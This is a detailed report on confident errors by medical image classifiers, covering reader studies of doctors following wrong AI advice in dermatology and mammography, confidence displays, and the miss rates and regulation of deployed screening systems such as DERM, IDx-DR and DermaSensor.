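Researchers can only test a classifier on shifts recorded in their data. Bungert and colleagues could leave a hospital out of training because the image files listed it, and Ricci Lara and colleagues could compare skin types for only two thirds of their photographs. HAM10000 contains no unpigmented lesions, so it cannot be used to test how confidently a network misjudges an unpigmented melanoma. Curators also tend to discard blurred and badly lit pictures, though clinics take such pictures every day.

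Image collections may also follow different labelling rules. Bungert and colleagues counted actinic keratosis as malignant, while Ricci Lara and colleagues counted it as benign. A network trained under the first rule and tested under the second would appear to make a high-confidence error each time it confidently recognised the lesion. Some of the drop in performance in any test on outside data may come from such labelling differences, and finding out how much requires checking the individual errors.

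Public test sets from elsewhere are most useful for ruling out a threshold. The retinal benchmark revealed a failure of deferral that a same-source test would have missed, but a good result there would not have guaranteed safety in a third country. To check that a threshold is safe for its own patients, a clinic needs its own cases. As with the HAM10000 test melanomas, if the classifier confidently calls none of about 60 confirmed cancers benign, the true rate of such errors is below 5% with 95% confidence. If 2% of the lesions the clinic sees are malignant, finding 60 cancers means following up about 3,000 lesions, including the ones that looked harmless.

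## Studies of doctors shown wrong AI advice

In many clinics, a doctor sees both the image and the classifier's answer before deciding, so a confident mistake harms a patient only if the doctor accepts it. People often accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. To measure this bias, researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and compare their answers with those they give alone or with correct advice.

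### Faulty advice about skin lesions

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues trained a network on HAM10000 and recruited volunteers online, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The volunteers diagnosed each dermoscopic image alone, then saw the network's output and could change their answer. Among 302 volunteers, seeing the probabilities of all seven classes raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability of malignancy did not help.

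A further round with 155 volunteers included faulty output. Whenever the network gave the right diagnosis the highest probability, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The volunteers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with genuine output and fell by a median of 6.3 points with faulty output. The faulty output reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although only 14 volunteers had more than ten years' experience.

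Switching the probabilities presumably gave the wrong diagnosis the confidence that the network had assigned to the right one, so many of the faulty outputs were artificial high-confidence errors. Real high-confidence errors may be harder to catch, because a network's own mistakes often involve lesions that resemble the predicted class, like the small, round cancers that Bungert and colleagues found among the benign lesions. A random wrong diagnosis can look absurd next to the image, such as "vascular lesion" for a brown mole.

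Volunteers who disagreed with the network also switched more often when it gave its own top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They usually kept a diagnosis that contradicted the network only if the network ranked it second or third. Halving the seven logits in the earlier example narrows the gap between "mole" and melanoma from 95 percentage points to 64, which might make a doctor who suspects melanoma more willing to contradict the network. Tschandl and colleagues did not show the same image with different probabilities to test this.

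Average results can hide this kind of harm. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 67,700 evaluations, found that clinicians at every level of training improved with AI help, and non-dermatologists improved most. If a classifier is usually right, the gains from its correct answers outweigh the losses from its few confident errors, even though the patients affected by those errors are worse off.

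### Less and more experienced readers

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

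| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a trial with a nearly perfect system would have made experience look irrelevant. Because a rating in the wrong category is not always a missed cancer, these figures are a better measure of how strongly the suggestions influenced readers than of danger to patients.

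*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a much smaller loss among people reading X-rays. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. These readers, like the skin volunteers, gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment could see the AI's suggestion while they rated each image. Answering first may protect readers from wrong advice, but the studies also differ in their images, readers and measures.

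The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and people with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to follow wrong advice. Beginners have a good reason to follow AI advice. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* describes a 2026 comparison of 652 physicians with three AI models on 1,117 skin cases. The best model was right 72.2% of the time, less often than expert dermatologists (74.2%) but more often than physicians with under three years of experience. A junior doctor who always followed that model would be right more often than one who ignored it, but would repeat all of its confident mistakes.

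*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered participants' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI output.

### Displaying the AI's confidence

If doctors trusted low-confidence advice less, an accurate confidence score could protect patients. An experiment published in 2024 tested the effect of displayed confidence on 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each received eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. The displayed confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right.

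The physicians gave the correct diagnosis in 89% of readings with correct advice and 25% with wrong advice. In one case, which resembled a confident miss, the patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI called the X-ray normal, 10 of 48 physicians diagnosed the hernia correctly, compared with 149 of 170 when the AI identified it.

The experiment found no evidence that displayed confidence changed how useful physicians thought the advice was or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. The effect of displayed confidence on accuracy depended on the physicians' expertise and on how the AI explained its advice. When the advice was correct, boxes marking the relevant part of the image helped more than a comparison with a typical example, but only at high confidence for non-radiologists and only at low confidence for radiologists.

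The experiment does not establish whether high confidence makes wrong advice more persuasive. Only about 70 of the 429 readings with wrong advice would have shown a confidence of 90% or more, and none showed the 97% or 99% that an overconfident network can produce.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images with AI suggestions. Low AI confidence made the clinicians agree with the system less and take longer to diagnose. According to the abstract, high confidence raised trust and led to overreliance, but the results section shows no significant change in trust at high confidence. The clinicians saw the different displays in a set order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison.

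In another experiment, ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), high model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and the researchers suggested that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong reasoning.

Cited sources, like displayed confidence, can make an AI's answer seem reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered written questions instead of assessing images. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the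 model was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the other 25. The experiment did not assign good and bad sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

Veeva's *Human AI uncertainty calibration for improved skin lesion segmentation* is a registered skin experiment that displays uncertainty. It has an estimated enrolment of 50 dermatologists, who diagnose each lesion alone before they see one of two kinds of AI support. The investigators expect one kind, a model fitted to each participant through training cases, to correct more wrong diagnoses than the other.

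### A warning zone for mammograms

The errors that matter most are false negatives. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a reader study of 60 mammograms in which the AI gave 14 false-negative and 14 false-positive suggestions. On the false negatives, radiologists reading without the AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity than those using it.

A display meant to reduce such harm was presented at the Radiological Society of North America meeting in Chicago, which ended on December 3, 2026. It sorts each mammogram into one of three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative results in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own judgement. The primary source is an abstract by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do. Hall (2026) reports the results in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation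 Bias*.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value (share of negative results that are right) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three-zone display | 95% | 94.6% |

Specificity did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading. The report's summary gives the display's sensitivity as 93%, but its table gives 95%. The report does not state how many readers or cases the study had. The three sensitivities in the table equal 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, so they may be based on as few as 60 readings of cancers. Bahl called for larger reader studies.

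If the specificity was between 60% and 90%, the negative predictive values imply that about half of the mammograms showed cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one in a hundred do. At a prevalence of 0.5% and a specificity of 75%, all three negative predictive values would exceed 99.7%, so the large difference in the table would almost disappear, though the gain in sensitivity might remain.

The display can help most when the AI is uncertain. A confident miss would fall in the rule-out zone, where the display marks the negative result as reliable, so a radiologist would have less reason to question it. The published averages do not show how readers handled such cases.

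### When dermatologists are sure

A doctor's certainty also affects whether a case gets a second look. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,910 suspected melanomas that dermatologists at eight German university hospitals removed. The dermatologists rated their certainty from 1 to 5 during the examination, without seeing any AI advice. Pathologists made the final diagnoses.

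The team compared the dermatologists with ADAE, an algorithm that combines 90 networks trained on 58,457 lesions. They set its decision threshold on one hospital's lesions and tested it on the remaining 1,571 lesions, which included 653 melanomas. The next table gives counts calculated from the published rates.

| Dermatologist's certainty | Lesions (melanomas) | Melanomas missed: dermatologist, ADAE | False alarms: dermatologist, ADAE | Balanced accuracy: dermatologist, ADAE |
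|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least sure) | 36 (13) | 6, 3 | 12, 6 | 0.508, 0.754 |
| 2 | 111 (34) | 17, 3 | 25, 30 | 0.588, 0.761 |
| 3 | 424 (141) | 64, 18 | 63, 96 | 0.662, 0.767 |
| 4 | 575 (206) | 55, 12 | 45, 118 | 0.806, 0.811 |
| 5 (most sure) | 425 (259) | 32, 15 | 13, 50 | 0.899, 0.820 |

The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose with each step in their certainty. On the lesions they were surest of, ADAE had lower balanced accuracy than they did, but only because it raised more false alarms. It missed fewer than half as many melanomas as the dermatologists in this group.

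The figures for the least certain group are based on only 36 lesions, and the 95% intervals for the two balanced accuracies overlap (0.357 to 0.688 for dermatologists and 0.608 to 0.895 for ADAE). The paper's tiny P values seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same lesions, which makes almost any difference look significant.

The dermatologists gave a certainty rating of 4 or 5 to half of the 174 melanomas they missed. If they had consulted ADAE only when unsure (ratings 1 to 3), it could not have helped with those 87. Using ADAE's diagnosis in place of theirs for ratings 1 to 3 would have caught 63 more melanomas and added 32 false alarms. Doing the same for ratings 4 and 5 would have caught nearly as many, 60, but added 110 false alarms.

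ADAE's confidence, also sorted into five levels, correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' certainty. An earlier comparison of a network with 29 dermatologists found no correlation (R = −0.06). Doctors and algorithms are often uncertain about different lesions, so the algorithm can be confident, and usually right, about a lesion that the doctor finds difficult. Its second look can therefore help in the hardest cases.

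At its highest confidence level, ADAE missed none of 137 melanomas, and at the next level it missed 9 of 202. These 9 misses were 1.4% of all 653 melanomas, compared with 13% for the dermatologists' misses at ratings 4 and 5. The two scales are not equivalent, and neither corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.9. ADAE was also trained on 5,106 melanomas, several times more than HAM10000 contains, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers trained on small datasets.

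A clinic that uses both a dermatologist and an algorithm still needs a rule for when they disagree. Heinlein and colleagues report that the dermatologist, the algorithm or both were right on 95.4% of melanomas and 90.7% of other lesions, and suggest that a combination could beat either alone. Reaching both figures would require knowing which of the two was right whenever they disagreed. If a clinic classified a lesion as melanoma whenever either one did, sensitivity would be 95.4% but specificity only 59%. The balanced accuracy would be 0.774, slightly below the 0.781 of the dermatologists alone.

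Doctors sometimes have to correct the algorithm, too. On lesions without pigment, dermatologists recognised 87.5% of the melanomas and the ADAE algorithm recognised 37.5%, although these rates probably come from only eight melanomas.

### Doctors' own overconfidence

A confident doctor is also less likely to reconsider a diagnosis. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew-language report for the news site Ynet, describes a study led by Eyal Bercovich and Rakefet Ackerman and published in *Radiology*. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. On the hardest images, they were right about 37% of the time but about 80% confident.

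Guessing would give 50% accuracy on a question with two answers, so the hard images must have misled people. If the researchers classed images as hard because many participants got them wrong, that selection explains some of the gap. Even so, like an overconfident classifier, these readers made many confident errors on a particular kind of image.

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026) tested 68 medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists on 50 skin images. Accuracy and confidence both rose with experience, and students were markedly overconfident. Overall, participants dismissed or overlooked 12% of melanomas.

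AI advice can make a doctor more confident without providing new evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because they noticed something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A confident but wrong "benign" could therefore reassure a doctor who had already made the same mistake, and a study that counts only changed diagnoses would miss this effect.

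### What reader studies cannot show

Reader studies usually include a much higher share of diseased cases than a clinic sees. In the test set of Heinlein and colleagues, 42% of the lesions were melanomas. Readers who expect cancer in about half the images may challenge an all-clear more readily than a doctor who sees one cancer in 50 lesions. Wrong advice is also often more common in these studies than it would be from a good product. In the mammography experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Readers who notice frequent mistakes may grow more careful. Both effects would make reader studies underestimate how often doctors accept a rare confident miss, but none of these experiments measured either one.

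Case selection can also exclude the worst human errors. Heinlein and colleagues included only lesions that looked suspicious enough to remove, so their study left out any melanoma that a dermatologist had confidently dismissed. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, notes that reader studies use images of lesions that researchers have already selected, cropped and confirmed.

Uncertain labels can inflate the measured rate at which readers follow wrong AI advice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured this rate on 50 images, and it fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers left out 23 ambiguous cases. In some of those cases, a reader counted as wrong for agreeing with the AI may have had a reasonable opinion.

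No patient is at risk in these experiments, so doctors may take less care than they would at work, or more because they know that researchers are watching. They usually cannot feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there or book a follow-up visit, any of which might reveal that a "benign" result is wrong. They also rarely work under the time pressure of a busy clinic. The share of doctors who accept a wrong answer is therefore only indirect evidence of how many patients would miss treatment.

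## Evidence from screening programmes and clinics

Several systems that screen patients are in routine use and could show directly how often a confident miss leaves disease untreated, but almost nobody has counted such errors. The user usually sees a category such as "negative" instead of a probability, and few of the patients whom a system clears have another examination that could reveal a miss. Makers and health services mostly publish total misses, which give an upper limit on the confident miss rate.

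### What retinal screening systems report

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy without an eye specialist reading the photographs. An operator takes two pictures of each eye, and the software returns one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient quality (*IDx-DR v2.3*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA record). A negative result ends with the instruction to "rescreen in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

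EyeArt, Eyenuk's competitor to LumineticsCore, reports on each eye separately. According to the FDA (2023), it returns "negative", "positive" or "ungradable" once for more than mild retinopathy and once for sight-threatening retinopathy. A third system, AEYE-DS, has the same kinds of output as LumineticsCore, according to Innolitics' *K221183*. None of these records lists a probability among the outputs. A diseased eye that scores just below the decision threshold gets the same "negative" as one that scores almost zero.

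EyeArt returns "ungradable" when a photograph is poor or missing, and alerts the operator to try again. The result does not indicate uncertainty about the diagnosis. In EyeArt's trial, 90% of participants got a result without eye drops to widen the pupils, and 99% did when drops were given where needed. The systems therefore defer because of bad photographs, but a sharp photograph of an unusual eye passes the quality check.

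In the main trial of IDx-DR, 819 people had both a software result and a diagnosis from expert graders. The University of Iowa (2018) reports that the software detected 173 of the 198 people with disease. It missed the other 25, or 12.6% (95% interval 9% to 18%). It cleared 581 people in total, so 4.3% of its negative results were wrong. EyeArt missed 3 of 73 diseased eyes with one make of camera and 4 of 72 with another. It missed one of 31 eyes with sight-threatening disease (95% interval 0.6% to 16%). The published figures do not show how many of these misses were made with high confidence.

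In both trials, expert graders checked every participant, including those whom the software cleared. In a clinic, patients whom the software clears are usually not checked again until their next screening, a year later. If that screening finds disease, someone has to regrade the old photographs to tell whether the disease is new or the software missed it the year before.

### Thai clinics and American veterans

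*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an observational study of nurses using Google's retinal system at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system's quality check rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because of poor lighting in the room. Nurses then had to refer patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when they thought the image looked normal. The check protects patients from confident errors on bad images, but rejecting so many creates pressure to loosen it.

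Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) measured missed disease in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. As a safety measure, retina specialists reviewed the images after the system had graded them, including the negatives. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%, and specificity was about 95% for both. Reviewers who miss more cases than the system can still catch some of its errors, but only if they don't miss the same cases.

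In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested each of seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 US veterans, regardless of image quality. Depending on the algorithm, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 51% to 86%, and between 6% and 17% of negative results were wrong. One algorithm missed about a quarter of the proliferative cases. Lee and colleagues did not link the results to product names, so a clinic could not use them to choose a system, and they did not report confidence. The results suggest that a trial sensitivity of around 90% may not hold on ordinary clinic photographs, much as deferral in the benchmark tests failed when the images came from another country.

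### Cancers that DERM marked for discharge

In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), the main system for skin lesions is DERM, made by Skin Analytics. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, a trained photographer or assistant takes a dermoscopic picture with a smartphone, and DERM labels the lesion as one of three cancers, one of three other conditions that need review, or benign. Patients whose lesions are all labelled benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway. DERM does not assess lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, or under the nails, so those go to a dermatologist.

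DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose score passes a fixed threshold, even if another diagnosis is more likely. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example: DERM would report melanoma for a lesion that is probably a harmless keratosis but also passes the melanoma threshold. The company set the thresholds to detect at least 95% of melanomas.

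A low decision threshold removes the low-confidence misses and leaves the high-confidence ones, as in the earlier example of the diseased eye. If the melanoma threshold were 0.05, every melanoma that DERM called benign would have scored below 0.05. The study does not give the actual thresholds.

Thomas and colleagues studied two hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge and could refer the patient to the hospital instead. The table combines data from the two trusts.

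| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Reviewer referred the patient instead | 583 | 734 |
| Skin cancers found among those referrals | 12 | 0 |
| Reviewer agreed with the discharge | 978 | 1,049 |

Without the reviewer, version A would have sent home at least 12 people with skin cancer, or 0.8% of its discharges (interval 0.4% to 1.3%). For version B, the upper end of the interval is 0.2%. These rates count only the cancers found through the reviewer's referrals. The 2,027 people whom both DERM and the reviewer cleared did not see a hospital dermatologist, so a missed cancer would be found only if the patient came back. When the study was published, none had come back to either trust with a cancer, but that count would not include a patient who went to another hospital or whose melanoma had not yet been noticed.

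Version A also labelled 3 of 16 rare cancers benign. One was a lymphoma, a diagnosis DERM cannot give. The other two were melanomas beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, and a panel later judged them unsuitable for the service.

Across both versions, the review led to 1,317 extra referrals, which uncovered 12 cancers, or about one for every 110 referrals. Hospital dermatologists discharged 476 of these extra patients. With version B, 734 referrals uncovered no cancers.

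### What NICE concluded and who checks now

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, allowed it to use DERM for three years from May 2025 on condition that the company collects more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) found no evidence that DERM detects fewer cancers than dermatologists, but noted that neither main comparison had tested whether the two were equivalent. In one study, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists reading photographs detected 97.0%. In the other, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person detected 93.8%. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

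In the company's data from NHS services, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them (32%) had a final outcome that could be used in the calculation. This leads to verification bias, which arises when patients with a positive result are more likely to get a definitive diagnosis than patients with a negative one. For example, if DERM flagged 970 of 1,000 confirmed cancers, its measured sensitivity would be 97%. If there were 30 more cancers among the discharged patients whom nobody followed up, the true sensitivity would be 94%, and DERM would have missed 60 cancers instead of 30.

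NICE says a review by a health professional could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, and it requires one for people with black or brown skin because there is little evidence on them. At the two trusts, patients with the two darkest skin types had 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, and only one was a melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma. DERM flagged it, but one case is too few to estimate a miss rate.

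For other patients, the review can be temporary. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second reader and moving to autonomous use once they have confidence in their local arrangements. Patients must consent to the use of DERM, and those it clears receive their results with advice to keep watching the lesion and to ask for help if it changes. The patient is therefore the person most likely to notice a confident miss, despite having just received a reassuring result.

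Autonomous use spread in October 2026, when DERM went live across 18 trusts in the South East of England, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* gives totals of more than 250,000 patient assessments and 25,000 confirmed cancers. If DERM flagged all of those cancers and its sensitivity was 97%, it missed roughly 770 others, though second readers probably caught some of them. An independent evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, an English health research body, found that DERM was accurate and safe but that data on the impact of missed cancers were limited.

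### DermaSensor's score

DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, is one of the few devices that show the user anything like confidence. A probe shines light on the lesion and an algorithm analyses the light that scatters back, so the device is not an image classifier. It is intended for doctors who are not dermatologists and have already found a lesion suspicious in a patient aged 40 or over. It displays "Monitor" for a negative result and "Investigate Further" for a positive one. Positive results also include a score from 1 to 10, where a higher score means a closer resemblance to cancer.

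Doctors biopsied all 1,579 lesions in the main trial, so the investigators could count the missed cancers. The next table is calculated from the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008*, and its "cancers" include severely abnormal moles.

| Result on the device | Lesions | Cancers | Share that were cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 1 | 202 | 13 | 6.4% |
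| Investigate Further, score 2 | 213 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Investigate Further, scores 3 to 5 | 412 | 41 | 10.0% |
| Investigate Further, scores 6 to 8 | 322 | 84 | 26.1% |
| Investigate Further, scores 9 and 10 | 139 | 69 | 49.6% |

The score tracks risk, but the device gives it only for positive results. A doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with a "Monitor" result gets no indication of how certain the device is. In this trial, lesions marked "Monitor" were cancerous as often as those with a score of 2. The overall miss rate was 4.5%, but the device missed 5 of 29 melanomas (17%, interval 6% to 36%).

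DermaSensor, the manufacturer, tells doctors that a lesion with a "Monitor" result has a 3.4% chance of being cancer. That figure comes from a trial in which 14% of the lesions were cancers. If 5% were cancers, the chance would be about 1.1%, even though the device would miss the same share of cancers.

Some of the misses may reflect unstable readings rather than confident ones. In a repeatability study of 64 lesions, two scans agreed on a negative result only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for positive results. Scores from 1 to 8 were the same on a second scan less than 37.5% of the time. A second scan might therefore catch some missed cancers, but it would also turn many correct "Monitor" results into referrals.

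The device's advice can also change a correct decision, an example of the automation bias seen in the reader studies. In one experiment with 77 primary care doctors, the advice led doctors to refer a cancer they had at first decided not to refer in 248 decisions. In 49 others, a wrong "Monitor" result led a doctor who had intended to refer a cancer not to refer it. The helpful changes outnumbered the harmful ones by about five to one. According to the FDA's summary, a false negative in real use would count as an adverse event, though someone would first have to discover it.

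### What regulators require makers to disclose

American regulators ask for accuracy figures for groups of patients. The labelling of retinal screening software must state clinical performance "for each output, with confidence intervals", according to the rule as reproduced by Innolitics. Because the outputs are categories, the rule does not prompt makers to publish how scores are distributed among missed cases.

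The FDA's newest rules for skin devices, in force since April 2026, cover software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer to assess suspicious lesions. Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) sets out the requirements:

- The device must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure clinically.
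- Doctors using it must be more accurate than doctors without it.
- The labelling must give sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and performance for each relevant group of patients.
- It must describe the patients in the training data and name any groups for whom the device may work less well.
- It must help users to interpret every output and explain the risks of misinterpreting one.

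A maker that displayed a confidence score would have to explain it under the last requirement, but the rules do not require a score, a calibration measure or a count of errors above a threshold. A device that missed one melanoma in ten would meet the 90% standard whether it scored the missed melanomas at 0.4 or 0.001. The order requires makers to study a device's performance after it goes on sale, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had wanted more information about real-world use before the agency relaxed its controls. The FDA replied that the available evidence was enough, partly because a trained doctor makes the diagnosis.

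In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The AI Act (2024) adds that instructions for high-risk systems must give accuracy levels and the information users need to interpret the output, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither law requires a confidence score for each patient. UK regulators require makers to monitor devices after sale, but Thomas and colleagues point out that neither the British nor the American regulator prescribes which data to collect or how often. The evidence NICE requested on DERM in 2025 covers accuracy, referrals and eligibility for assessment, but not confidence scores.

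### Finding the missed cases

Counting confident misses in a clinic requires both the score behind each patient's negative result and a later diagnosis that does not depend on the software. Clinics can easily store the score, but the diagnosis is hard to get because doctors cannot justify a biopsy for thousands of people whose lesions look harmless.

Expert review of a random sample would work for a system that often makes mistakes. At version A's rate of 0.8%, a review of 1,000 DERM discharges would find about eight cancers if the experts recognised them all. At version B's rate, which is probably below 0.2%, the same review would find fewer than two on average, too few to draw conclusions about their scores.

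Matching discharged patients with a national cancer registry would cover everyone, including those who later went to a different hospital. It would take years to produce results and would miss cancers that nobody had yet diagnosed. Doctors would also have to review the original image to decide whether the cancer was already visible. None of the published evaluations of DERM, DermaSensor or the retinal systems described here has done this and reported the scores for the missed cases.
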